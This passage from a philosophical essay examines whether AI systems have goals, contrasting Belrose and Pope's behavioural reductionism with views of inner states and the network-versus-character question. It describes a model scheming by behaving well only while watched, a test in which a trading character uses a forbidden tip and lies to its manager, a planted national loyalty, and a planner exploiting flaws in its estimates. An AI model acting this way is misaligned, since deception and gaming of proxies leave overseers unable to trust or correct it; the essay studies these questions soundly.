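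Belrose and Pope give the example of an imaginary hospital planning system. A language model suggests many plans, another program estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Although the system might seem to want to avoid lawsuits, if it considered enough plans, it would find ones that exploited flaws in the estimates, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating. It would not blackmail the hospital's managers to keep its estimates low. Belrose and Pope conclude that a low estimate is not the system's true goal.

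This example is a good warning against assuming that a whole system pursues an objective because one of its parts is labelled "objective". An inner-state realist can accept the example because the estimate, unlike the heating controller's stored target, does not function as a goal for the whole system.

Belrose and Pope also claim that a system's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. They argue that a change in goals that made no difference to behaviour in any situation would have no practical consequences. Critics replied that someone can reject souls and still hold that goals are brain states rather than patterns of behaviour. Belrose and Pope had already granted in a footnote that their argument was not airtight. One critic compared their view to behaviourism, which psychologists abandoned. Another thought the view was probably right about language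 models and wrong about people.

A disagreement can be about a real fact even if it has no practical consequences, but it is then harder to settle. In Davidson's case of two motives for one compliment, the difference in motive would still show in behavior. Suppose one colleague praises you because she wants your vote, but would otherwise do it out of kindness, while another praises you out of kindness, but would otherwise do it for your vote. Both would praise you in almost every situation, but if you lost your vote, the first would hesitate for a moment before her kindness took over, and the second would not. The device that looks up its actions in a stored list is a clearer counterexample, because goal reductionists would have to give it the same goal as any device that always acts in the same way.

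Reductionism about goals does not rule out scheming. Like the careful flatterer, a schemer behaves well while people are watching and differently once it is safe to do so, and "behaviour in some possible situation" includes what it would do then. When a critic objected that a system could robustly pursue goals without a separate slot for them, Belrose and Pope replied that they had not meant to deny that goals describe some AI systems well. Either view therefore leaves open the practical question of what a system would do if nobody could stop it.

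### The network or the character

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein asked in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argued that the models have inner states that represent the world, by the standards of several leading theories of representation. Desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein left open whether the models' dispositions are stable enough.

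Stability is a problem partly because it is unclear whether the intentions would belong to the network or to the character it plays. The same network can speak as a helpful assistant, a secret agent or a pirate. In one test that Smith and colleagues discuss, the prompt casts the model as a trading program called Alpha, which receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If Alpha trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. If Alpha then lies, one can say that it intends to deceive its manager. But the network may only be continuing a story about Alpha, and the real user, who wrote the story, is not deceived.

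A human actor's intentions are separate from his character's. The actor who plays Iago has no wish to ruin Othello, but he does intend to give a good performance and catch the train home. It is not clear that a language model has any such performer behind the characters it produces. Belrose and Pope dismiss the idea of an "inner actress" with strange motives of her own as untestable speculation.

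The hypothesis view makes the question easier to answer, because the best explanation depends on which data we want to explain. Suppose we prompt a network to play a dishonest trader in 500 conversations and an honest auditor in another 500, and it plays both parts well. Within a trader conversation, "it wants to hide the tip" predicts what comes next. Across all 1,000 conversations, that hypothesis fails half the time, while "it plays whatever part the prompt describes" almost never fails. The concealed intention then belongs to the character, if it belongs to anything. One could still ask whether playing parts is a goal of the network or only a description of how it works.

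If a model with a planted loyalty to one country favoured that country while playing a trader, an auditor and a pirate, and kept doing so after someone told it to stop role-playing, it would make more sense to attribute the loyalty to the network than to any one character. Researchers can test for this by changing the character and checking whether the model still favours the country.

People who investigate AI systems often have to attribute motives before they know whether those motives belong to the network or to the character it is playing. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed a motive to a group of AI agents based on records of what they had done. Such a finding can help predict what similar agents will do in similar conditions in either case, but the remedy depends on where the motive lies. Changing the prompt may be enough to remove a character's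 motive, while a motive that persists through every character would probably have to be trained out of the network.
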